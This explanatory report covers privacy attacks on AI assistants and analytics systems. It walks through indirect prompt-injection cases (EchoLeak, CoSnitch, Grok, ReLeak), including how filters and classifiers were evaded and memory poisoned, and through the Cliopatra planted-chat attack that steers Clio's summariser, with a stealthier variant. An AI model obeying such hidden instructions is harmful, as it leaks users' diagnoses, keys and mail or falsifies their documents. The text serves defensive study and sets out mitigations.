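Reading the replies for personal details is better, but automatic judges disagree about what they find. For *PrivacyEvalClaw*, Nakka, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 125,000 replies from five models to requests that used 55 jailbreak techniques. They gave the replies to guard models, which are trained to flag unsafe text, and to general language models instructed to judge leaks. Some judges lacked the necessary skill. One guard model reported that an encoded string contained the number 123456789 and resembled a taxpayer number, when the string actually decoded to "Aladdin:open sesame".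 Other judges defined a leak differently, for instance disagreeing on whether advice on finding someone's document number counts.

The team's proposed judge, PrivacyEvalClaw, is a language model with 33 tools, including guard models, decoders, detectors for personal details, a tool that answers specific questions about a reply and another that analyses disagreements. The model makes an initial assessment, chooses tools that might resolve uncertainties, and gives a verdict with reasons. The team compared its verdicts with human labels on a sample of 350 replies. In the table, Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

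| Judge | Agreement with people | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 12 guard models | 50.7% | −0.02 |
| Best guard model | 69.2% | 0.34 |
| Majority of 5 language models | 70.4% | 0.34 |
| Best single language model (Qwen3-8B) | 80.3% | 0.60 |
| PrivacyEvalClaw with Qwen3.5-27B | 81.1% | 0.63 |
| PrivacyEvalClaw with Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.4% | 0.71 |

People labelled 218 of the 350 replies as disclosures, so a judge that always answered "disclosure" would have scored 62%, well above the guard models' majority vote. The gain from the tools is less clear, because PrivacyEvalClaw with Qwen3.5-27B was less than one point better than a single smaller model and cost about 15 times as much per reply as Qwen3.5-27B without tools.

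Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a leak was real, because PrivacyEvalClaw's rules count any concrete value attached to a named person as a disclosure, including one the model has made up. Most of the people came from the Enron emails, which, to the team's knowledge, did not contain the values requested, so many of the "disclosures" are probably invented. One reply gave a man's bank account number as 1234567890, and this counted as a disclosure even though one tool flagged the details as looking fabricated. The approach makes sense for testing whether a model will comply, and a false medical record can also harm someone, but the resulting count is likely to be much too high as a measure of leaked data.

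Nakka, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage*, checked whether models' answers were true as well as whether the models gave them. They altered the internal workings of three models, which ordinary chat users cannot do, to make them answer questions about public figures' sexual orientation. GPT-4o-mini judged at least one answer factual for 69% to 90% of the figures for whom this worked, depending on the model. Human checking was limited. Some correct answers could also be luck, because each model had 66 tries per person and the question has few possible answers.

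Testers can largely rule out lucky guesses by planting canaries in the prompt, such as a random ten-digit phone number, which a model is very unlikely to guess. Real attackers don't have the answers to check against, but they can repeat a question and see whether the reply changes. This helps but isn't conclusive. In one of Das and colleagues' conversations, the attacker predicted depression on every rerun, but the patient had adjustment disorder.

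## How can a web page or email turn a summary into a leak?

A summary can leak private details even when the user hasn't asked for them. Suppose Marta Lind has connected an assistant to her inbox, which contains a letter from her clinic about her thyroid. She asks it to summarise a web page about new rules for ferry crews. The page's author has added white text on a white background, which Marta can't see but the assistant processes. The hidden text contains instructions to search the user's inbox for medical letters and put any diagnosis in the web address of a picture.

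If the assistant follows the attacker's instructions, it writes an accurate summary and adds a picture whose address ends in "hypothyroidism". When Marta's browser tries to load the picture, it sends the whole address to the attacker's server. The server can log the address even if the picture doesn't exist. Marta might notice only a broken image icon.

This kind of prompt injection is called indirect. The user's request is innocent, so training a model to refuse suspicious users doesn't help. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers can make the attack less likely to work by telling the model to ignore instructions in web pages. But attackers can word an instruction in endless ways, and the same model may follow it on one run and not on the next.

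### Three conditions for theft

Willison argues that this kind of theft requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. If any one of these is missing, an attacker can't steal Marta's diagnosis this way.

If the assistant had no access to Marta's inbox, the hidden instructions couldn't make it leak the letter. But even without the inbox, many chatbots have other private data, such as the user's name, rough location and earlier conversations, and Marta has discussed her thyroid with a chatbot.

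The attacker can instruct the assistant only if it processes text by people Marta doesn't trust. Most useful summarisers do process such text, because people mostly want summaries of things other people wrote, and anyone who knows an email address can send text to its owner's inbox.

A tool that sends email obviously meets the last condition, but Willison also counts anything that makes a web request, including loading an image or offering a link for the user to click. The summary itself can leak private data if the attacker can read it, as with the published summaries of a system like Clio.

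An engineer can check these conditions from a list of what the assistant can access and do, without guessing how often the model will follow a hidden instruction. The conditions also help explain how companies have responded. Willison lists 17 cases up to June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route that the data took. The models could still follow instructions in a web page, so the next route out created the same problem.

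### EchoLeak

When an office worker asks Microsoft 365 Copilot something, the assistant searches their mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats for relevant passages and adds these to the model's prompt. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reported that the security company Aim had found an attack, which it named EchoLeak, that could steal this material.

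The attack began with one email from any outside address. The employee never had to open it, but Copilot had to retrieve it while answering an ordinary question. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the researchers made retrieval more likely by writing a long email about many routine office topics, so that many different questions would each match some part of it. Ravia says this worked for various topics but gives no success rate, so it is hard to know how many emails a real attacker would need to send.

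Microsoft's first safeguard was a classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions. The email got past it because its instructions were addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its replies, but this filter missed links written in a less common format. It also missed images written that way, which mattered more because a browser loads images without a click.

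The browser would still load images only from approved sites, but the researchers found that one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch content from any other address on request. The employee's browser therefore contacted Microsoft, which passed the request on to the attacker with the stolen data inside. Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, but the email included an instruction not to mention the email itself, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect it.

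The attack could expose anything in Copilot's prompt, including the whole chat history and any files and messages it had retrieved. Ravia says that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting could have prevented it. Microsoft said the attack had affected no customers. In their academic case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to click on anything.

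Ravia proposes treating it as a warning sign when an email from outside the company makes the model draw on data from inside it, and calls this an "LLM scope violation". A detector that judges the email's wording will struggle, because the wording could pass for normal instructions to an employee. A ban on scope violations would need exceptions, however, because answering a customer's question about an order also means looking up internal records at an outsider's request.

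### Copilot in August 2026

Researchers kept finding other ways to get data out of Copilot. In October 2025, Cybersecurity News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* described an attack that began when a user asked for a summary of a spreadsheet. Instructions in white text on several sheets redirected Copilot to the user's recent emails, and the attack used Copilot's diagram-drawing feature to get the data out.

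The security company Varonis found three more flaws, each of which began with one click on a link that looked legitimate. The first, Reprompt, let an attacker get past the guardrails of the consumer version by making the same request twice. SearchLeak affected the business version. Taler (2026) reports in *SearchLeak* that the flaw exposed login codes, emails, meeting details and private company files. The Next Web noted that Microsoft's extra guardrails for businesses didn't stop it.

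The third was public by August 2026. Varonis' *CoSnitch* describes how large amounts of sensitive data could leave through Copilot without setting off the alarms security teams usually rely on. If a user had linked an email account, the attacker could obtain the full text of messages and any passwords in them, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data*. The United Nations University reports that CoSnitch affected only Copilot Personal, the consumer version, and not Microsoft 365 Copilot.

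One version of CoSnitch needed only a request to summarise a web page. The researchers hid instructions in the page, and Copilot returned a normal summary while saving those instructions to its long-term memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. The instructions could then affect every new chat. UNU says they survived password changes and a change of device, and that the user could remove them reliably only by reviewing and resetting the memory. In Marta's case, the data leaves within seconds of her request, but a poisoned memory can expose things she writes a month after opening the page, when she has no reason to connect the leak with it.

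### Grok and a flaw without a fix

Adversa AI, another security company, demonstrated a similar attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot, that did not require a linked inbox. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reports that an ordinary request to summarise a page was enough to send the user's chat data to an attacker, with no click and no warning. The researchers had disguised the instructions in the page so that filters scanning it as static text could not recognise them. According to Arntz's *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026), the attack could take the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and conversation history.

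Adversa AI could still reproduce the attack on 19 August, about two months after reporting it. The company also tried the technique on Google's Gemini, to produce forbidden content rather than steal data. Its success rate there had fallen sharply since June, but Google hadn't fully blocked it. Because the two tests had different goals, they don't show that Gemini protects private data better than Grok does.

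### ReLeak

By December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak was part of a larger company, Cato Networks. In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) announced three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each began as EchoLeak did, with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering a work question (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). Microsoft's defences against injected instructions blocked none of them.

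One attack put confidential data in an image address, which Microsoft's Bing service fetched, much as Teams had done in EchoLeak. Another made Copilot save a document containing a link with the data in it, and the data left the company when Microsoft's background software processed the file. The last used Copilot's tool for running code, which should have had no network access. The researchers got around this restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. Cato knew of no affected customers.

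Faisal points out that each ability Copilot gained, such as writing files or running code, became another way for data to leak. This fits Willison's earlier observation about fixes and suggests that companies should check the three conditions again whenever they add a feature, even one that seems unrelated to email or privacy.

The time to a fix varied a good deal.

| Flaw | Researchers told the company | Company fixed it | Source |
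|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | By 11 June 2025 | SiliconANGLE |
| Reprompt | August 2025 | January 2026 | The Next Web |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | Varonis |
| Grok | June 2026 | Not by 25 August 2026 | Arntz |
| ReLeak, code tool | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | Faisal |
| ReLeak, saved files | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | Faisal |
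| ReLeak, images | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | Faisal |

Microsoft took at most 50 days to fix the ReLeak flaw it rated critical, but about eight months to fix CoSnitch. Anyone else who found any of these flaws before it was fixed could have exploited it.

The researchers work for companies that sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to make their findings sound alarming. Microsoft's patches are good evidence that the flaws in its products were real. No patch confirms the Grok finding, although Adversa AI reported repeating the attack over months. These cases show that the attacks are possible in widely used products, but they are very limited evidence of how often criminals use the attacks or how often one would succeed against a random user.

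### When the summary is false

Hidden instructions can also change a summary to mislead the user without leaking private data. For example, invisible text in an email might make the assistant report the wrong meeting time or replace a supplier's bank account number with the attacker's.

Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, describes how hidden instructions in a Word file made Copilot quietly change a report and copy the instructions into the finished document. When someone used that document as the source for another, the instructions spread again. Two patches from Microsoft did not fix the underlying flaw.

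Falsifying a summary requires only one of Willison's conditions, untrusted content, so neither blocking every route to the outside world nor disconnecting the inbox prevents it. The reader's best protection is to check important facts against the original, though this uses up some of the time the summary saved.

An attacker can also combine the two kinds of attack. UNU warns that instructions in Copilot's memory could suppress information or make a real security warning look harmless. A user who mainly reads summaries of their inbox might then miss the warning that someone had stolen their data.

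### Controlling what goes out

Models can't reliably ignore hidden instructions, so many defences are designed to limit the damage when some get through. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that promise to detect 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds. A control on outgoing data, such as a browser that refuses to contact unknown servers, doesn't have to recognise the attack, so the wording of the malicious email makes no difference.

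**Blocking unapproved addresses.** The assistant, or the browser displaying its reply, can contact only the sites on a list. This would have protected Marta if the attacker's server wasn't on the list. The main difficulty, as EchoLeak and ReLeak show, is that an approved service may pass requests on to any address it is given. Data can also leak if the list covers only some kinds of request. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes Copilot flaws, since patched, in which restrictions on images left other types of web request open.

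The list therefore has to cover every kind of request and leave out any service that will forward one. Users get fewer working links, which can make false summaries harder to spot, because a summary of a news story is harder to check without a link to the story. Someone also has to maintain the list, and employees will complain each time it blocks a site they need.

**Not loading remote images** stops data from leaving without a click, so an attack needs at least some help from the user. Text summaries mostly just look plainer, but pages that rely on charts or photographs lose more. A company could reduce this loss by having its own server fetch images when the assistant first opens the page, before the model has written anything, so that the image addresses can't contain anything from the user's inbox.

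Blocking images in the chat window isn't always enough to prevent a leak. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, describes a flaw in Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks. The agent could send messages containing external images to the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened one, the requests to load the images carried data out. That data could include download links that worked without a password. Since a short request could give away an entire file, limiting the length of outgoing requests would offer little protection.

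**Asking before sending** means that the assistant pauses to show the user what it is about to send, and where. Marta would probably refuse if she saw her diagnosis in the address of a picture on a ferry website. But the Cowork case shows that a seemingly harmless exception for emails to the user's own inbox can undo this protection, because the email itself can contact a stranger's server.

Asking the user to approve every outside image would interrupt them too often. If an assistant writes 40 summaries a day, each with five outside images, it would ask 200 questions a day, and most people would soon approve them without looking. Adversa AI suggests a narrower rule that restricts only actions whose details derive from fetched content. The software would label each piece of text with its origin, so that it could check requests built from a stranger's web page but not those the user typed.

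That would spare Marta many pointless questions, but the labels are hard to maintain. Once a model has rewritten several sources into one paragraph, software can't easily tell which source produced a particular word. The cautious solution is to treat everything the model writes after processing an outside page as untrusted, but then Marta would get more questions again. Adversa AI also recommends raising an alert on the whole sequence of events, such as fetching a page, reading chat history and contacting a new server, because each step can look normal by itself.

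**Separating private data from untrusted text.** The assistant can have the web page summarised by a model with no access to the inbox, chat history or any tools, then display the result. Hidden instructions can still distort the summary, but the model has no private data to leak. The assistant must also keep the summary away from any model with private data, because the summary could pass on the instructions. Willison quotes a similar principle from a paper on design patterns for AI agents, which says that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with consequences. Given what happened in CoSnitch, saving something to long-term memory should count as such an action.

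For a public web page, this is the best of the four options, because a summary of ferry regulations needs nothing from Marta's inbox. She would lose little except the convenience of asking follow-up questions that involve both the page and her inbox, such as whether the rules affect the medical certificate her clinic sent. A stricter design could let the isolated model return only a fixed type of answer, such as a date, which ordinary software then compares with the private records. That works for questions the developer has anticipated, which probably don't include Marta's.

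Separation has much greater drawbacks for an inbox, where a stranger's message sits beside a letter from the clinic. The assistant would have to summarise each email in isolation and list the results without letting any model combine them. For 60 emails, that would take 60 separate runs and give the user 60 short summaries, when they probably wanted one paragraph on what everybody had decided about the budget.

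## How can planted conversations expose one person in a group summary?

When a company publishes a group summary that contains stolen data, the attacker doesn't need a separate way to get the data out, as they would in an attack through an email or web page. If Marta Lind's diagnosis gets into one of Clio's published cluster descriptions, the attacker can read it there.

Annamalai and colleagues built their planted-chat attack, Cliopatra, on this principle. They released the paper in March 2026 and revised it that autumn for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The main figures in the March version include lucky guesses, while the revision focuses on cases where the attacker can be confident of the answer, so the two versions give quite different percentages for much the same attack.

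### What the attacker knows

In the main test, the attacker knows one person's age, gender and a single symptom, and wants to find out which disease that person mentioned to the assistant. A colleague could easily know this much about Marta, who is 61 and keeps rubbing her numb fingers. The attacker also has a list of possible diseases (47 in the test), which gives them a small advantage in searching the published summaries, although a real list would be longer.

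The attacker also needs to know which models Clio uses and its minimum cluster size (50 in this test), but can learn both without inside help. The 2024 version of Clio used publicly available models, and the smallest cluster in one screenshot from the Clio paper contains 51 conversations.

Annamalai and colleagues suggest that if only the company's staff can see the summaries, an outsider could plant the chats and a curious employee could read the result.

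### Why 49 chats are enough

A planted chat has to end up in the same cluster as Marta's. Clio groups conversations by the meaning of their facets, so the attacker writes a request about a 61-year-old woman with numb fingers, hoping that Marta's facet contains similar details.

Clio's extractor, the model that writes the facets, is instructed to leave out personal information. But when the team gave Claude's extractor 100 medical chats, 49 facets still included the disease, 53 the patient's gender and 22 the age. The attacker cannot influence this step, but the rest of the attack depends on it. If Marta's facet mentions only a health question, a later model has no diagnosis to reveal.

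The extractor would normally paraphrase a planted chat and lose the attacker's exact wording. To prevent this, the attacker includes instructions in the chat that make the extractor repeat a chosen passage as its answer. The passage describes the patient and contains an instruction for a different model, which will summarise the cluster. The extractor copies the passage into the facet, so the instruction reaches the summariser intact.

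That instruction is for the summariser to include any medical history in the cluster. The planted chats mention symptoms but no diagnosis. If Marta's chat is the only other one in the cluster, the only diagnosis is hers, and a summariser that follows the instruction will publish it.

The number of planted chats matters too. With a minimum cluster size of 50, the attacker plants 49. If Marta's chat joins them, the cluster has 50 members and Clio can publish it. Otherwise it has 49 and Clio discards it. The cluster's appearance therefore tells the attacker that somebody else's chat is in it, even before they read the description. (A stranger's chat about similar symptoms could also bring the total to 50, so the attacker still has to check that the details fit.)

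The minimum was supposed to hide Marta among 49 other people, but the attacker wrote all 49 of the other chats. The summariser's random sample of 50 facets doesn't protect her either, because here it includes the whole cluster.

According to Ted, in *Research highlight*, a post on a privacy consultant's blog, experts have known for decades that k-anonymity is vulnerable to attackers who can add their own records. The new element is prompt injection, which gets the summariser to report something found in only one record.

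Because of Clio's account minimum, the attacker can't send everything from one login. If that minimum were also 50, they would need 49 accounts.

### Finding the right summary

Once the summaries are released, the attacker has to recognise the planted cluster. The simplest method is to search the text for the known age, gender and symptom, then for any disease on the list. This misses summaries that use other words, such as "elderly man" for a 90-year-old or "kidney infection" for pyelonephritis, so the team also gave all the summaries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked it to work out the disease.

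A summary that includes somebody's exact age might alert a human reviewer, so the team designed a stealthier version of the attack. It tells the summariser to leave out the age and gender and include a random number that only the attacker would recognise. With Claude, the share of relevant summaries containing an age or gender fell from 100% to 18%, and the attack worked about as well as before. This could matter for Anthropic, whose staff check cluster descriptions before giving them to outside researchers. But the team didn't test these summaries on human reviewers, who might question an unexplained number.

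### How the team tested it

Attacking real people's chats would have been unethical, so Annamalai and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 100 chats about invented patients, based on an artificial medical database. They added each one in turn to a random sample of 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with older OpenAI models. Then they planted the attacker's chats, ran their copy of Clio and looked for the patient's disease in its output.

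They repeated the experiment with four model families, using a small model as the extractor and a large one as the summariser. Three of the families, Qwen, Llama and Google's Gemma, are open-weight. The Claude version paired Claude Haiku 3, the extractor in the original Clio, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the original summariser was no longer available. The team left out the privacy auditor and tested it separately.

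Some diseases are easy to guess from the symptoms, so the team measured how often a guess would be right without Clio. Given only the patient's age, gender and one symptom, Sonnet 4.5 named the right disease 22% of the time.

### Confirmed answers and lucky guesses

In one version of the attack, the attacker always answers, using such a guess when the summaries don't help. The table shows how often that answer was right, along with results for two earlier steps.

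| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease still in the target's facet | 73% | 39% | 51% | 49% |
| Planted chats in the target's cluster | 89% | 46% | 52% | 43% |
| Right answer, text search plus guesses | 71% | 37% | 37% | 34% |
| Right answer, model as reader plus guesses | 81% | 44% | 42% | 39% |

The 39% for Claude, a headline result in March, includes some correct guesses, so it doesn't mean that Clio exposed 39% of the patients.

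The revised paper deals with this by letting the attacker abstain. With Qwen, the attacker extracted a disease for 65% of the targets and abstained on the rest, and about 98% of those answers were right. With Claude, it extracted a disease for 17% of the targets, and every answer was right.

These figures fit the earlier ones well. With Claude, the attacker got 34 answers right when it always answered. If 17 of those came from Clio, the other 17 came from 83 guesses, a success rate of about 20%, close to the 22% that guessing achieves alone. So about half of the successes with Claude came from guessing. With Qwen, about 64 of the 71 right answers came from Clio.

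Success rates that include guesses also depend on how well the attacker guesses. When the team gave the guessing model a worked example for each disease, its accuracy without Clio rose from 22% to 36%. The attack's success rate with Claude rose from 34% to 44%, although nothing about Clio had changed.

The 17% is therefore the better estimate of how often this copy of Clio leaked a diagnosis that the attacker could identify. It comes from 100 chats, so the true rate could plausibly be about 11% to 26%. The high precision is worrying for the people affected, because a colleague who only suspected that Marta has a thyroid condition would have good reason to believe it after finding it in the planted cluster.

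Claude's lower rate is partly due to Clio's prompts, which Anthropic wrote for Claude models. The planted chats reached the right cluster for 43 targets, but even then they often produced no clear answer. Sometimes the disease was missing from the facet, or the summary used words that a text search would not find.

The attack succeeds more often when the attacker knows more about the target. The team generated new patients with at least five symptoms each and told the attacker five of each patient's symptoms. The attacker then extracted a disease for 77% of the targets with Qwen, 37% with Gemma, 26% with Claude and 23% with Llama. Knowing five symptoms also makes it much easier to guess the disease, which then succeeds 50% of the time.

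### API keys

The team also tried the attack on API keys, which let programs use online services, because nobody can guess a random key. They made 100 chats in which a user asks for help building an app for a particular company and includes a key of 24 random letters and digits. The attacker knew the kind of app and the company's name, and used the planted chats to ask for the key instead of a medical history.

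With the Claude models, the attacker recovered the exact key in 56% of cases. In the other 44%, the extractor had left the key out of the facet. Every key the extractor kept therefore appeared in a published summary, which suggests that the later stages offered almost no protection once the attacker had placed the planted chats correctly.

The 56% figure is probably too high for ordinary chats, however. The invented users all asked for the company name and key to appear exactly as written, which is a natural request in code but may have made the extractor more likely to copy both into the facet. The experiment is better evidence that the attack works on other kinds of data than of how many keys would leak.

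### Larger crowds

The system is designed for millions of conversations, so the team repeated the 1,000-conversation test with up to 100,000 conversations from WildChat. They kept the average cluster at 50 conversations, so the number of clusters grew from 20 to 2,000. With Claude and five known symptoms, the attacker abstained on 74% of targets in the small sample and 98% in the largest, while confirmed diagnoses fell from 26 to 2.

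The planted chats ended up in the same cluster as the target's chat less often, probably because the target's chat could join many more clusters about similar subjects. Most of this improvement doesn't show in the success rate that includes guesses, which fell only from 63% to 52% because half of the guesses were right anyway.

Two cases in 100 are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could be from under 1% to about 7%. If it is 2%, an attacker would have to try 50 people on average, planting 2,450 chats, to confirm one diagnosis. Annamalai and colleagues argue that this is still a serious breach, because privacy should be judged by what happens to the worst-affected person, not by the average. That is a fair standard for a system that promises to protect everyone. But a 2% chance is not very attractive to an attacker who wants to know about Marta in particular.

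A larger minimum cluster size would make the attack harder in a different way. Suppose the minimum were 1,001, and the attacker planted 1,000 chats that all landed in Marta's cluster. Clio would publish it, but the summariser would still receive only 50 randomly chosen facets. The chance that Marta's is one of them is

50 ÷ 1,001 ≈ 5%

In the other 95% of cases, the summariser can't reveal the diagnosis, whatever its instructions, because the attacker's own chats have crowded Marta's out of the sample. This protection depends on keeping the sample small. If Anthropic raised the minimum to 1,001 and also gave the summariser 1,001 facets, Marta's would be included every time.

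Sampling also makes the attack harder. Suppose Clio analyses 1% of all conversations. The attacker must plant about 4,900 chats to get an average of 49 into the sample, and exactly 49 will be selected only about 6% of the time. Marta's single chat has a 1% chance of selection. The sample would therefore contain her chat and exactly 49 planted ones in roughly 1 attempt out of 1,700.

If more than 49 planted chats end up in the cluster, Clio publishes it whether or not Marta's chat is there. The attacker can then learn something only if the summary names a disease. Annamalai and colleagues point out that the attacker can abstain whenever the result is unclear, so the rare successes would still be reliable. But planting more chats can't make Clio select Marta's chat.

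### Why the auditor missed the leaks

The team tested Clio's auditor with the five-symptom attack on samples of 1,000 conversations. Across the four model families, the attacker confidently extracted a disease from 163 summaries. The team did not use the stealthy version of the attack, so these summaries could openly contain a patient's age and gender.

The auditor flagged none of the 163 as a privacy violation and gave 57.7% of them its safest rating, 5 out of 5. The team tried an auditor from the same model family as the rest of the system, then Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every family, and neither blocked any summaries.

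Each of the auditor's explanations was reasonable on its own. There were no names or places, ages and genders are common knowledge, and the symptoms and diseases were generic. A description of a 61-year-old woman with numb fingers and an underactive thyroid fits many people. It identifies Marta only to someone who knows that the other 49 chats are fake, and the auditor receives only the cluster's name and description. A more capable model would have the same problem unless it was also told where the description came from.

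Anthropic's own tests of the auditor had gone much better. Tamkin and colleagues gave it 1,237 cluster descriptions, and it correctly classified 98% of them as private or safe. They made the private ones by inserting fictional private details, such as names, addresses and financial information, into safe descriptions from real clusters. This tests whether the auditor can find identifying details in a text, but gives little indication of how it will handle details that are harmless separately and dangerous in combination.

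The same weakness affects Anthropic's evidence that Clio's layers work together. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the auditor rated about 10% of the original chats as containing private information. The share fell to about 1.5% after extraction and to zero in the final summaries. All three figures come from the auditor, so they would miss any leak it can't recognise.

People can disagree about what Clio was meant to protect. The lists of personal details in its prompts don't include diagnoses, so one could argue that the auditor worked as instructed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the lists end with "and so on", and that the Clio paper describes the whole system as privacy-preserving. They also chose the API-key test partly because company names are proper nouns, which the prompts forbid. Their view is more persuasive from the user's side, because Marta's diagnosis reached a colleague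 even without her name on it.

A stricter auditor could reject any summary that combines an age, a gender and an illness, but it would also remove legitimate clusters, such as questions about menopause from women in their fifties. The stealthy attack is also designed to avoid such a check. Checking the facets behind a summary seems more promising, because 49 nearly identical requests look suspicious even when the finished description does not. Clio's published design has no step for removing duplicates. An attacker could get past a simple duplicate filter by paraphrasing the planted chats, but the chats would still need to mean almost the same thing to stay in one cluster.

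### How close the test came to the real system

The attack succeeded against a copy of Clio that used its published prompts. This is good evidence of a flaw in the design, but weaker evidence of how often the attack would succeed against Anthropic's live system, which nobody has tested in this way.

The invented chats probably made the attacker's task easier. Annamalai and colleagues found them similar to real chats, but the instructions for writing them required each to mention the patient's age, gender, symptoms and medical history, and real users often leave some of these out. If Marta had asked only whether thyroid trouble can make fingers numb, the planted chats would have had less to match.

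The attacker also knew which models to prepare for, and the team found that different models needed different injected instructions. The team has only partial evidence that the attack would survive a change of model. Haiku 3 dates from early 2024, and Anthropic said that year that it planned to keep moving Clio to its latest models. A newer extractor might resist the planted instructions better or keep fewer diagnoses in its facets. It might also follow instructions more faithfully, including the attacker's, so without a test it isn't certain whether the attack would work better or worse.

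The attacker must also add the chats without being noticed. Clio has helped to catch coordinated accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that in one case it revealed many accounts using the same complex prompt for sexual role-play, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Because Clio groups chats by meaning, it also caught some campaigns that a search for matching text would have missed. But forty-nine chats among millions are much harder to spot. Anthropic keeps the exact number of clusters secret, because knowing it could help people work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

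Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes large networks of fake accounts as a common tool in distillation, the copying of a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers. Early evidence suggests that new defences have reduced the amount of data these campaigns collect by 90% to 99%. This doesn't show how easily someone could plant 49 chats, because the defences target the collection of very large quantities of data, and a patient attacker could write a few dozen chats by hand.

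Soon after the first version appeared, Ted criticised Anthropic for overlooking planted data in its original privacy analysis. Ted also noted that the experiment took place in laboratory conditions, that sampling probably reduces the risk, and that Anthropic did not appear to share Clio's output publicly. Anthropic has since put aggregate results online, but it considers planting impractical.

### Systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google

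Other companies analyse their users' chats in similar ways. Annamalai and colleagues examined published descriptions of three such systems and outlined how an attacker might adapt Cliopatra to each. They didn't run any of these attacks, so they haven't shown that any would work.

| Company | Protection for each chat | What comes out | Possible weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Clio) | A model writes a facet without personal details | Free-text summaries of clusters | Instructions can pass through the facet to the summariser |
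| Microsoft (health chats) | Automatic redaction, then a summary that avoids the user's own words | Cluster names written by a model | Instructions might control the grouping as well |
| OpenAI | Automatic redaction, then fixed labels from five classifiers | Results combined over 100 users | Planted accounts could fill up a rare group |
| Google (ATLAS) | Redaction that covers health information, then summaries for sorting into categories | Categories of use | Redaction may miss details, and rare categories may stand out |

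Microsoft's system is the closest to Clio. It summarises health conversations without reproducing what users wrote, but its description doesn't explain how Microsoft enforces this. If the only safeguard is an instruction to the model, a planted chat might override it, as happened with Clio's extractor. A single model also does both the grouping and the summarising, so an attacker might be able to tell it to group the planted chats with Marta's, rather than having to hope they land near hers, as with Clio.

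OpenAI's design removes the easiest target by not publishing free-text descriptions of clusters. Its classifiers choose from fixed lists of up to 333 labels each. A label such as "health advice" can't contain Marta's diagnosis or an API key, however an attacker words a planted chat. Annamalai and colleagues accept that open-ended theft of this kind would be unlikely.

Their remaining concern is rare combinations of labels. If very few users share a combination, an attacker could add 99 accounts with matching chats and see whether the group reaches the 100-user minimum. This would reveal much less per attempt than Cliopatra does, because even if the labels named individual diseases, each set of planted accounts could test only one. Testing all 47 diseases in the medical experiment would take 4,653 accounts, and other users' chats could distort the count at any point.

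Google's redaction is supposed to cover health information as well as contact details, financial records and government identifiers. If it works, it removes the information that Cliopatra was used to extract in the medical tests. Annamalai and colleagues object that redaction tools don't find everything. Their facet results support this for language models, but they didn't test Google's tool. It is also unclear whether the system writes free-text summaries before assigning categories or assigns fixed labels directly. Free-text summaries could carry planted instructions from one model to the next.

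## How fast are redaction filters, and what gets past them?

A redaction filter finds the personal details in a text and masks them. In the housing office, it could filter the tenant's letter before the model receives it. If the filter masked the tenant's name, no jailbreak could make the model reveal it, because the model would never have received the name. The filter could instead check the finished summary. The model could then use the whole letter, but any name the filter missed would stay in the summary. Either way the user waits a little longer, so a filter has to be fast as well as thorough.

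### Four ways to redact one sentence

Suppose a clinic's notes contain this sentence: "Marta Lind, 61, pilots the Skerrow ferry and wants Dr Brandt to ring 412-555-0142 about her thyroid."

The simplest filter, the kind Mehta used in CanaryBench, is a list of fixed text patterns (regular expressions). Here, a pattern for three digits, three digits and four digits separated by hyphens would match the phone number, and the program would replace it with [PHONE_NUMBER_1]. The filter would miss "Marta Lind" because names have no fixed format. If the clinic's software has the name of the person whose record it is processing, it can also search for that name, which would catch Marta but not Dr Brandt.

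A name recogniser is a small model trained on text in which the names of people, places and organisations are marked. It classifies each word by its form and the words around it, so it can mask "Brandt" without a list of doctors' names. It might also mask "Skerrow", although it can easily miss rare place names. Two popular free tools are spaCy, a language-processing library, and Microsoft's Presidio, which combines spaCy's recogniser with patterns for data such as phone and card numbers.

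Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is a classifier that labels every token (a word or part of a word). According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), there are 33 possible labels, including one for tokens that aren't personal. The other 32 combine eight categories of personal information with four positions, so in "Marta Lind", "Marta" should get the label for the beginning of a private person's name and "Lind" the label for the end. The program chooses the most probable valid sequence of labels for the whole text, because picking the most likely label for each token separately could produce invalid sequences, such as an end with no beginning.

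The eight categories are people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Privacy Filter should therefore mask both names and the phone number in Marta's sentence. It would probably leave in her age, job and illness, because those aren't on the list.

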